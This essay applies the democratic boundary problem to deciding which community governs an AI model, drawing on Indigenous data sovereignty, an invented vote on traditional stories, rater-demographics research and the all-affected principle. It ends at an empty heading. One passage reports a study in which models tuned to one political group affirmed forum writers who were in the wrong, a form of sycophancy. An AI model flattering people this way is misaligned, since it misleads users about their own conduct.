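# The Boundary Problem in Deciding Which Community Governs an AI Model

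## What the boundary problem is and what there is to decide about a model

The boundary problem is how to decide who belongs to the group that will make a democratic decision. It arises for an AI model whenever a community, and not the developer alone, is to govern the model. Suppose an Indigenous people has finished a language model in its own language. Elders gave recordings, the school gave its dictionary, and two engineers trained the model. The project's committee now calls a meeting to vote on the rules, such as whether a tourism company may use the model or a university may copy it. Before the first vote, someone asks who may vote. The people's government keeps a roll of enrolled members (those it officially recognizes as belonging to the people), but a few of the recorded elders are not on it, and many enrolled members do not speak the language. The teachers who will use the model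 every day come from somewhere else. The people at the meeting cannot settle the question by voting, because they have not yet established whose votes count.

The meeting is imaginary, but tribal governments in the United States have already begun to build AI tools. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that the Morongo Band of Mission Indians uses to check its customs against council resolutions, ballot referenda and ordinances. The Cherokee Nation has a legal assistant that draws on tribal court decisions and its chiefs' executive orders. Both nations have governments that can decide about these tools. A model built by a language society or a group of volunteers may have no such body behind it, and even a government may face people who say it does not represent them.

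### A vote cannot choose its own voters

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great writers on democracy had neglected the boundary problem, which got its name only in 1983, from an essay by Frederick G. Whelan. Whelan argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so the group must already exist and can't be created democratically. He concluded, in a passage Arrhenius quotes in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution to disputes" about boundaries. Whelan hoped that admitting this would temper the larger claims people make for democracy, above all the claim that it is the only foundation of legitimate government.

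The British lawyer Sir Ivor Jennings had already made this point in 1956, when he wrote that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." This was his objection to self-determination, President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine that peoples should choose their own governments, which he called ridiculous. The lawyer Anthony Whelan (not the Whelan who named the problem) quotes the line in *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (1994) in order to defend Wilson, but the peace settlement he describes tends to support Jennings. In Schleswig, on the border of Germany and Denmark, the inhabitants voted in small units after the First World War, and the new border followed the results unit by unit. The Czechs received their state as a single unit, including many border areas where Germans were the majority. Because of how someone had drawn the units beforehand,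 Germans in Schleswig counted as a people with a claim of its own, while Germans in Czechoslovakia counted as a minority.

At the meeting about the model, the difficulty unfolds like this:

1. The meeting wants to vote on a rule for the model, and for that it needs a list of voters.
2. People dispute the list. Since it will shape every later rule, it is itself a political decision with wide effects, and democrats hold that such decisions call for a democratic procedure.
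3. The meeting therefore votes on the list. That vote needs a list of voters too.
4. The second list is open to the same dispute as the first. A vote on it needs a third list, and so on without end.

Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, gives nearly this argument. In practice, a founder, a court or a council can halt the regress at any point by announcing the list. But that list lacks the democratic warrant that step two demanded, and every rule the voters later pass rests on it. Agreement among everyone present does not help, because nobody has asked the people the list leaves out.

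One proposed solution is to decide who is included by a test instead of a vote. Theorists have proposed including everyone whose interests a decision affects (the all-affected principle), everyone whom it binds or coerces (the all-subjected principle), or everyone who shares a national, social or cultural identity (the affinity principle). Theuns objects, with the first two in mind, that someone has to apply the test. If a test admits everyone whose data went into the model, for example, someone must still decide whether to include a woman whose voice is heard for four seconds in the background of a tape, or the grandson of a speaker who died in 1960. Those decisions distribute power over the model, so whoever makes them needs a mandate. This is a fair objection to the claim that a test removes the boundary problem. It is less damaging to the tests themselves, because a dispute over forty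 hard cases is much smaller than a dispute over the whole list.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, answers Frederick Whelan differently. Democracy can be a practical method of taking decisions or an ideal, such as the just distribution of influence. A method is justified by some further goal, and that goal also settles who should vote. Someone who favours voting because it makes people better off, for example, should distribute votes in whatever way makes them best off. Whelan's complaint applies only to democracy as an ideal, and Arrhenius thinks the all-affected principle is already part of that ideal. The point about methods is more useful to the community with the model. Keeping the language alive, as a purpose for voting, favours different voters from preventing engineers from ruling over elders. People who disagree about the purpose will still disagree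 about who should vote, but they will know the source of their disagreement.

### Keeping the old lines, or leaving every line open

Some philosophers conclude that the boundary problem has no solution and that any choice of unit is largely arbitrary. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, observes that people who accept this respond in two ways. Conservatives keep existing units, above all nation-states. They admit that the borders are accidents of history but argue that new borders would be just as arbitrary. A conservative at the meeting would let the people on the current roll decide, without asking how the roll came about.

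Miller replies that redrawing boundaries has benefited democracy in the past. Typically, the old boundary enclosed populations that found it hard to live together as one people, and federal division or secession gave each of them a working democracy. He sees no reason to think that such revision has ended.

Another problem with the conservative course is that existing units are seldom neutral between the parties. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to a referendum in Northern Ireland and in the Irish Republic, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would regard both of those units as a kind of international gerrymandering. Both may be dedicated democrats who think a fair vote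 should decide, but keeping the existing units would settle the dispute against one of them.

The radicals draw the opposite lesson, that every boundary stays permanently open to challenge, particularly from the people it excludes. Miller worries that democracy seems to need a fairly stable membership that can make coherent decisions over time, and that a permanently disputed boundary puts the working of democracy in question. Governing a model requires the same stability. A university that takes a five-year licence has to know that the body which granted it will still have authority next spring. A committee that retrains the model every year cannot also reopen its own membership every year. Together, the two objections support a boundary that lasts for years but that people can still move when they have a good reason. This is sensible, but whoever must define a good reason still has most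 of the problem to solve.

### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller separates the boundary problem into three variables, and thinks much of the literature has gone wrong by treating it as a single question about who gets a vote. The constituency is the set of people entitled to take part in a decision. The domain is where, and to whom, the decision applies. (Dahl used "domain" for the people who make up the unit, so the word can mislead in older texts.) The scope is the range of issues that the constituency may decide. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and few people would call Oxford undemocratic for that reason. For an AI model, the domain has to include uses as well as places and people, because the same software can serve a classroom in one place and an advertising agency on another continent.

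The three are aligned when the people who decide live in the area where the decision applies, nobody else lives there, and the issue is properly theirs. This is rare. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, though many people from the surrounding suburbs regularly drove into the city. Arrhenius imagines the United States government planning a nuclear test and asking its citizens whether to hold it over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. A large majority votes for the border, and nothing was wrong with that vote if existing states are the right units.

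Miller's scheme is useful in practice because it shows three ways to fix a misalignment, two of which are easy to miss if the only question is who gets a vote. Suppose the people's model also translates medical advice, and clinics of a neighbouring people, who speak nearly the same dialect, start to rely on it. Decisions about medical vocabulary now affect patients who have no say in them. The community could give the neighbours a vote, which changes the constituency. It could restrict the medical function to its own clinics, which changes the domain. Or it could hand medical vocabulary to a joint board of both peoples and keep control of everything else, which changes the scope. Miller makes a similar point about fishing quotas: fishermen obviously have an interest in them, but that does not settle whether a local, national or regional body should allocate them.

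### Five decisions about one model

"Governing a model" covers many separate decisions. *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), a statement from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network that promotes Indigenous control of data, lists a long series of stages for data alone, from the first idea of a dataset through collection and analysis to sharing and storage. A model adds more, and at least five decisions come up for nearly every model.

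| Decision | In plain words | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which recordings, texts and records go into the training? | The people in them, their families, and the holders of the knowledge they contain |
| Behaviour | How do the trainers teach the model to answer, in which dialect, and what should it refuse? | Everyone who reads or hears its output |
| Use | Who gets access, and for which tasks? | The people let in, the people turned away, and those on whom the users use it |
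| Copying and adapting | Who may take the model and change it? | Anyone, anywhere, who meets a copy |
| Withdrawal | When does the model, or an old version of it, go offline? | Everyone who has come to depend on it |

The group entitled to decide how data is used may be much smaller than the people as a whole. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, cite a 2019 Smithsonian Institution policy under which some cultural material may be the private domain of particular individuals, clans or societies. If a song belongs to one clan, a vote by the whole people to train a model on it seems hardly more legitimate than a vote by strangers. Permission for one purpose also does not extend to another. Gray and colleagues cite the case of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona, whose members gave blood samples for a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers used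 the samples in unrelated genetic studies, the Tribe sued in 2004, and the case was settled in its favour.

Decisions about a model's behaviour, by contrast, affect a wider group of people. Gray and colleagues report that a panellist at a 2025 conference described how a fluent Navajo speaker had tested ChatGPT and found that it mispronounced real words and confidently made up others. Such mistakes mainly harm learners, who must later unlearn them and who may not belong to the people whose language it is. So the group with the strongest claim over the recordings may share few members with the group harmed by bad output.

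The decisions also constrain one another. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. Once a community lets others download them, it cannot switch off their copies, so it gives up most of its ability to withdraw the model later. Decisions about use can also affect data, because, as Gray and colleagues warn, text that users type into a public AI program can become training material for that program. And some of the five decisions may never have been the community's to make. The Cherokee Nation built its legal assistant with Microsoft's Copilot, so it can choose which documents the assistant draws on, but not how Microsoft trains or retires the underlying model.

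Having a separate electorate for each of the five domains has drawbacks. Dahl and Frederick Whelan both saw that tying the vote to a person's stake in a decision would require a new set of voters every time, and both counted this against the principle. Miller adds an argument from political equality. The minority in a single vote loses and has had no influence, but over a long run of varied votes in one stable group, each member can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, provided that the same majority does not win every time. This favors one standing constituency for most decisions about a model, with exceptions for particular issues, such as clan songs or medical vocabulary, where that constituency differs greatly from the people who have a stake.

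### Indigenous data sovereignty

Communities have begun to assert control before philosophers have settled the boundary problem. The main existing practice of community control is Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, from them or from their lands. Carroll and colleagues define "data" broadly to include census and health records, oral histories, clan knowledge, and information about lands, skies and animals. Indigenous peoples need to make this claim because non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most of these data.

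The older of its two best-known statements comes from Canada. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* traces the acronym to a 1998 meeting of the committee that steered a health survey of First Nations and Inuit. It began as OCA, for ownership, control and access, and the committee soon added a P for possession. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as an individual owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of research, including planning and resources. Access means that First Nations can get information about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else may. Possession is physical custody of the data, which the Centre describes as the mechanism by which a people can assert and protect ownership. Possession matters as much for a model, if not more, because a community that formally owns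 the weights but stores them on someone else's servers depends on the server's operator to honour a withdrawal.

OCAP belongs specifically to First Nations, and each Nation may interpret it in its own way. The CARE principles cover Indigenous peoples in general. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them in November 2018 in response to an open-data movement that wanted more sharing and paid little attention to history or to differences in power. The letters stand for collective benefit (Indigenous peoples should gain from the data), authority to control (they set the rules for it), responsibility (those who work with the data owe the people respectful relationships and help building their capacity) and ethics (the people judge harms and benefits by their own values). The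 Alliance wants a people's own rules to come first where they exist, and a community that has none may use CARE as a guide.

Both sets of principles are mainly about data, and they apply most directly to the top row of the table. Gray and colleagues use a broader term, Tribal digital sovereignty, for a Tribal Nation's authority over its whole digital ecosystem, including networks, software and new technologies such as AI.

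Carroll and colleagues hold that the rights belong to Indigenous peoples and their nations, which retain the right to determine for themselves "who is the sovereign and who belongs." A health service, charity or business may be wholly Indigenous and still lack that inherent sovereignty, so on this view a language charity that builds a model does not become its rightful governor by building it. The regress over who decides the boundary ends with the nation. This position resembles the conservative course that Miller describes, but it has a better justification than the idea that all lines are equally arbitrary. These peoples governed themselves before the surrounding state existed, and outsiders have too often drawn lines for them.

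However, it does not make the domain match the constituency. Carroll and colleagues count information about non-Indigenous individuals who live in Indigenous communities as part of Indigenous peoples' data. Suppose a clinic on a reservation adds its staff records to the training data, and one of the nurses is not Indigenous. The nation's decision about the data applies to her, but she has no vote on it if only the nation's citizens may vote.

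## How the choice of voters changes the model's rules

A voting rule turns voters' opinions into a decision. The same rule can produce the opposite decision if different people vote, even when no one's opinion changes.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the answer. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, supplies tests for such functions. Anonymity requires that the answer not depend on which person holds which preference. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one possible answer to another, the system not give the one they like less.

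Both tests apply only to the n people already in the formula. A system can treat all of them alike and still ignore half the people with a claim to be included, and a group of ten that agrees unanimously may no longer do so once an eleventh person joins. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, but leave the weight of each group to a prior "meta-governance" decision. They want that decision to be democratic too, perhaps made through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would have to choose the council, which again raises the question of who may vote.

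### An invented vote on traditional stories

The following case and its numbers are invented. A people has a model in its own language, and its committee proposes letting the model retell traditional stories to anyone who asks. No clan or family has special rights to these stories. Six groups have some connection with the model, and the more distant a group is from the community, the more it supports the proposal.

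| Group | People | Share in favour | Number in favour | Users of the model | Users in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Enrolled, speaks the language, lives at home | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| B. Enrolled, does not speak it, lives at home | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| C. Enrolled, speaks it, lives away | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| D. Enrolled, does not speak it, lives away | 25,000 | 70% | 17,500 | 9,000 | 6,300 |
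| E. Speaks it, not enrolled | 15,000 | 80% | 12,000 | 11,000 | 8,800 |
| F. Outside users | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | | 61,500 | 50,000 | 37,500 |

The last column assumes that the users in each group think like the rest of the group. If everyone on the list votes and a simple majority decides, six possible lists give these results:

| Who may vote | Votes in favour | Voters | Share | Result |
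|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled members at home (A, B) | 3,000 + 8,000 = 11,000 | 30,000 | 36.7% | Fails |
| Enrolled speakers (A, C) | 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 | 15,000 | 40% | Fails |
| All enrolled members (A to D) | 3,000 + 8,000 + 3,000 + 17,500 = 31,500 | 60,000 | 52.5% | Passes |
| All speakers (A, C, E) | 3,000 + 3,000 + 12,000 = 18,000 | 30,000 | 60% | Passes |
| Everyone listed (A to F) | 31,500 + 12,000 + 18,000 = 61,500 | 95,000 | 64.7% | Passes |
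| Users of the model | 1,200 + 800 + 2,400 + 6,300 + 8,800 + 18,000 = 37,500 | 50,000 | 75% | Passes |

Each person holds the same opinion in every row, and only the set of eligible voters changes. The proposal loses by 8,000 votes among enrolled members at home and wins by 3,000 when members who live away can vote too. Even "let the speakers decide" is ambiguous, because enrolled speakers reject the proposal and speakers as a whole accept it. If a cautious committee required a two-thirds majority for something as sensitive as traditional stories, the proposal would pass only if the users decided, and it would narrowly fail among everyone listed.

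### When the boundary matters

How far the result moves when a list grows depends on two quantities. If newcomers make up a fraction w of the enlarged list, then

new share = old share + w × (share among newcomers − old share).

Among enrolled members at home, 36.7% are in favour. Among the 30,000 members who live away, 68.3% are. Adding those members to the voter list would make the two groups equal in size, so the new share in favour would be the average of the two, 52.5%. Newcomers change the decision only if there are enough of them, and their opinions differ enough, to move the total across the threshold. Discounting absent members' votes, or weighting votes by each person's stake, would also change the result by changing how much each group counts.

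If support in all six groups lay between 55% and 65%, the proposal would win a simple majority on every list in the table. People left off the list might still resent it, but their exclusion would not have changed this rule. A community could therefore survey the groups first to find out whether the choice of list would affect the result. However, anyone who has seen the survey results can then favour the list that suits them. An opponent of retelling the stories may argue for a residence requirement, for example, while a supporter may argue for including every speaker. To avoid this, an outsider could run the survey and report only whether all the proposed lists would produce the same result.

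With three or more options, the method of counting can matter as much as the list of voters. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives an example in which 30% of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 wins if the rule is to pick the answer with the most first choices. Answer 1 wins with 55% if the answer with the fewest first choices is dropped and its supporters switch to their second choice. Mishra uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no single voting rule is the democratically correct one for training a model, even when the raters represent the users perfectly. The vote on the stories has only two options and uses majority rule throughout, so the differences between its rows come entirely from the boundary.

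### Raters as voters

A community may vote on a general rule but can hardly vote on every sentence a model produces. Developers usually shape a model's behaviour with ratings. People compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. The raters are in effect the constituency for the model's behaviour, though usually nobody chose them for that role. Mishra pointed out in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because data work is cheap in those countries, and that raters in general did not resemble users.

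*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to record whose preferences went into such data, linking every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reports experiments using the same data, describes the dataset as having 1,500 participants across 75 countries, including samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant wrote a request and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

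PRISM made it possible to train on the preferences of a single country, but someone has to decide which countries to include. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada to tune reward models, which replace human raters by predicting their scores. The researchers left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they regarded these as the majority view. They also left out several countries where too few people had taken part in 2024, so those countries got no reward models of their own.

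PRISM is less suited to measuring how much countries disagree. Only one person rated each prompt, so a Chilean and a Canadian who gave different ratings were also rating different conversations. In addition, 99% of the comparisons were in English.

### How much countries and groups disagree

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Meta, avoids this problem by showing people in different countries the same requests. It used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as how to overcome stage fright, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers picked the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

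Most of these sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values. People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but the five national distributions looked much alike, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries.

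This is surprising because the same dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest the reason is that the requests were everyday and non-political. The survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, which few people think about when asking for tips on public speaking. For such requests, which of the five countries the raters come from may matter little, at least for these values. The finding probably does not apply to a rule about traditional stories, which is closer to the questions on which countries differ.

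The countries differed in how often people chose Llama's default answer, which the main analysis leaves out. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If each choice had been a vote on whether to keep the default, an all-American electorate would have kept it. An electorate with equal numbers of Americans and Indians would have dropped it, with 48% voting to keep it. Differences in values may not fully explain the gap, because Americans read the answers in the original English while most other participants read translations.

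Even a well-chosen group of raters has little influence if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, traditional values appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. When they asked the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

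Using varied answers made a large difference to training. The researchers had an AI judge pick the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional, and trained models on its choices. With the usual sets of answers, the trained models expressed that value better than the originals only about as often as chance would predict. With the varied sets, they did so roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The team then used varied answers to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people's choices on the same question.

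Several other surveys found only small differences between some groups. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) measured attitudes to AI as a source of emotional support in seven countries. The British and Americans were clearly more favourable than people in the other five countries, but Germany, France and Spain did not differ significantly. German voters alone would probably choose much the same rule on emotional support as German, French and Spanish voters together, but adding British voters could change the rule.

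In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged the better course of action in each scenario, producing about 23,000 judgements. People in all the recorded demographic groups were similarly likely to prefer actions that showed a given trait. However, groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios, and the researchers recommend repeating the study with a broader range of cultures.

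National borders also made little difference in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. The two countries' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the five.

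Raters' gender, politics and race mattered more than whether they were American or German. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. For these questions, a committee would do better to focus on balancing men and women among its raters than on balancing Americans and Germans.

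However, raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and agreement was low even among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political camp. A handful of women, for example, would not reliably represent what women in general think.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether such differences carry over into a model. For each of seven models, they trained one copy on one group's ratings and another on an equal number of ratings from a contrasting group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was also about 5 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant, but none was large.

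How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a bigger effect. When they kept every rating, training lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained models. When they replaced the ratings of each answer with the majority view, the reduction was 16 points, and when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed, it was 4. The 8-point difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority view was more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data, because majority voting merges several ratings into one and a unanimity rule discards most of the answers. Still, a committee that decides who should rate but lets an engineer decide how to combine the ratings may be delegating the more important choice.

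Conservative and Black participants had rated emotional awareness more generously, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible explanation is that generous raters give weak answers good marks, so training does less to correct them. But another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so the lower scores reflect its standard. The groups themselves might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings.

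Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, scored models against each group's own answers instead. They used Pew Research Center opinion surveys to tune four fairly small models to 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income and marital status. They tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before tuning, a model picked a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. After tuning, it picked its own group's answer 40.6% of the time and the other group's 28.0%. Simply telling a model which group to represent had little effect (30.2% against 28.2%).

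The choice of group clearly changed the opinions the models expressed, with the largest difference between models tuned to Democrats and those tuned to Republicans. But the tuned models still gave their own group's most common answer less than half the time. The same amount of training also helped some groups more than others. The untuned models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and tuning roughly doubled the gap. The untuned models also matched men better than women, but tuning improved the match for women about three times as much, so the tuned models matched women better.

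Tuning also changed how the models behaved on matters outside the surveys. The researchers gave them 200 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. Three of the four models affirmed the writer more after being tuned to Democrats, and all four did so less after being tuned to Republicans. Nothing in the posts signalled a political group, so the change came from the tuning. In Miller's terms, a constituency with authority over one set of issues had also affected the model's conduct on others.

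It is unclear how common such side effects are. Ali and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found that using women's rather than men's toxicity ratings did not significantly affect emotional awareness. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences they found between groups could be due to chance in training.

People seem to notice when developers tune a model with cultural values in mind. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a global dataset for this purpose, reports a blind comparison in which evaluators preferred a tuned model to an untuned one 66% of the time overall. The figure was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but 58% in Brazil, which was not significantly better than chance. The comparison does not show how much it matters whose values go into the tuning, because evaluators did not compare models tuned to different countries.

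The invented community would find little in this research about its own divisions. The studies compare countries and broad demographic groups, not speakers with non-speakers or members at home with members abroad. Six of the 1,095 raters in Ali and colleagues' study were American Indian or Alaska Native. A people that wants to know how much its groups disagree about a model will have to survey them itself.

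## Everyone the model affects

The most familiar way to decide who should vote on a rule is to ask whom it affects. Dahl held that anyone touched by a government's decisions should have "the right to participate in that government." Arrhenius puts it more loosely, saying that the people "relevantly affected by a decision ought to have, in some sense, influence over it." Both are versions of the all-affected principle, which *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces to a Roman legal maxim that all must approve what touches all. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion we would find, but he also saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected his country so much.

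The difference between the two wordings matters for a model because Dahl's covers only governments, so it doesn't apply to a language society or a group of volunteers. Arrhenius's covers any decision by anyone, but "influence" may mean less than a vote. He also shows that the right constituency can change while the deciding body stays the same. For example, what a school board in Waco, Texas, puts in its curriculum doesn't concern Icelanders, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use does if it destroys the ozone layer.

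Turning the principle into a list of voters requires four things: the options, a forecast of what each option would do to whom, a view of which effects count as effects on a person's interests, and a threshold below which an effect is too small to matter. In the invented vote on traditional stories, the third is the hardest. Suppose an elder never uses the model but is distressed that strangers can call up the stories at any hour. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the principle has to exclude "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at his neighbours' homosexual relationships. Otherwise people could get a vote on anything simply by objecting to it. The elder's case is similar if the stories are only information, but not if telling them is something the people do together, under rules that the model would break. Deciding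 whether to count him requires first choosing between these descriptions, and that choice is a large part of what the vote is about.

### Why being affected might earn a say

One of the two defences Miller finds for the principle is that people who take part in a decision can protect their interests. Before the twentieth century, for example, parliaments of men made laws that deeply affected women, who had no say in them. But a vote protects only those who can change the result. A small group that joins a large electorate may lose every time, and in the worst case the majority hardens its position when the newcomers challenge it. A hundred patients who depend on the model's medical translations would get very little protection from a hundred votes among 60,000.

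The other defence holds that a group may impose a decision on people only after a process of justification in which they could take part, so that even the losers have had a chance to put their case. Miller doubts that having interests at stake is enough to entitle someone to take part. He thinks people affected by a body's decision can normally demand only that it give their interests due consideration, and there are ways to secure that without giving them a vote.

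Some evidence suggests that people value being heard, apart from what they get. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman take this to support a "relational" case for democratizing AI, which holds that developers should listen to the people their systems affect because that is how one treats people as equals. They acknowledge that participants may instead have found, by trying out alternatives, that the division was already the best one available. In either case, the experiment measured whether people thought the procedure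 was fair, not whether it was. It also involved small groups whose members could talk to one another, so it supports consultation more than a mass vote.

### Goodin's argument for including the whole world

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that anyone who accepts the all-affected principle must accept a far larger electorate than Dahl had in mind. His argument, with a gloss by Lagerspetz at the last step, runs as follows:

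1. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins.
2. Which option wins depends on who votes.
3. So nobody can tell whom the decision actually affects, and therefore who may vote on it, until the vote is over.
4. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any of the options might affect.
5. The options are not fixed either, because someone has to choose what to propose. People therefore need a vote on "any proposal or any proposal for proposals."
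6. Almost any dollar or hour could go to some other use, so nearly everyone has a possible stake in nearly everything.

Goodin accepts where this leads. Ideally, he writes, nearly every living person would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world."

Step 1 is right, and it exposes a flaw in counting only the people whose situation changes. Suppose the committee has money for one new tool, either a reading tutor for schoolchildren or an interpreter for hospital patients. If it builds the tutor, the patients' situation doesn't change, so the count leaves them out, even though they lost the chance to get an interpreter. Comparing the options with each other instead of with the present would include the patients, but it still wouldn't include anyone on another continent.

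Step 2 is true only sometimes. It holds for the vote on the stories, but not where every group leans the same way.

Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, disputes step 3. He imagines two neighbouring towns whose decisions affect only their own residents. If the border moves a few blocks, some residents change towns, and the towns may then decide differently. But each town's decisions still affect only its own residents. The principle therefore does not determine a single border, but Fung does not think this makes it incoherent.

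The principle requires a group of voters E whose decision would affect exactly the people in E. Fung's towns show that several groups can meet this condition, but sometimes none can. Suppose the engineers need old family recordings, full of gossip, from one of two villages, and each village would rather they took the other's. If only the eastern village votes, the engineers take the western recordings, and the decision affects only people who had no vote. If only the western village votes, the reverse happens. If both vote, the decision affects only one of them. Goodin is right that actual effects cannot define the electorate in cases like this, and step 4 is a sensible repair. Both villages should vote because either could have its recordings taken.

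The argument jumps from two villages to the world in its last two steps. Step 5 is right that if a committee never puts withdrawal of the model on its agenda, it never has to count the people who would benefit from withdrawal. But a narrower remedy would be to let outsiders who can show a serious stake put a proposal on the committee's agenda, without giving them a vote on everything else.

Step 6 would do little damage if extra voters did no harm, as Goodin argues. He says people with no interest at stake would vote more or less at random, so their votes would cancel out and leave the decision to those who care. Lagerspetz tests this with 1,000 people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not. Even if each of the million votes by tossing a coin, their votes rarely cancel exactly. The gap between their yes and no votes has a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000, as large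 as the whole affected group. The thousand would lose about 16% of the time even if they were unanimous, and if they split 600 to 400, their majority would lose about 42% of the time.

Lagerspetz's own objection is that real voters act on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices rather than voting at random. He adds that if over-inclusion were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without wronging anybody, so long as the newcomers got equal votes, and every demand for autonomy would be pointless. This is close to the situation of an Indigenous people inside a much larger state. In the invented case, enrolled members at home reject the proposal by 8,000 votes. If the vote also included only the 20,000 outside users, 90% of whom want the stories, the proposal would pass by 8,000.

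Goodin grants that a world electorate is impractical and asks for the nearest workable alternative, but it isn't clear which alternative is nearest. If the whole world cannot vote on the model, it does not follow that all citizens of the surrounding state should, because the reasons against the larger electorate may be just as strong against the smaller one. Arrhenius treats the principle as part of an ideal and thinks it can still rank workable arrangements, as a utilitarian ranks rules of thumb by the happiness they produce. Lagerspetz replies that the utilitarian has a single quantity to compare, while nobody has said how to measure distance from an electorate of everyone. He thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and concludes that the principle cannot draw boundaries at all.

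Fung's version is more useful to a committee. A person should be able to influence an organization if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply affect that individual's important interests." Few people on other continents would qualify to influence a small people's model. The drawback is that the boundary changes whenever the model's effects change. Frederick Whelan complained about needing new voters for every decision, and Fung answers, "Guilty as charged." Fung points out that people already belong to unions, school councils and local boards, and cope with having a say in several places. His answer works better for influence in general than for votes, because a committee can start consulting a new group of patients next month but can hardly rewrite its electoral roll every time a clinic installs the model.

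### Suitors, job candidates and the right to be heard

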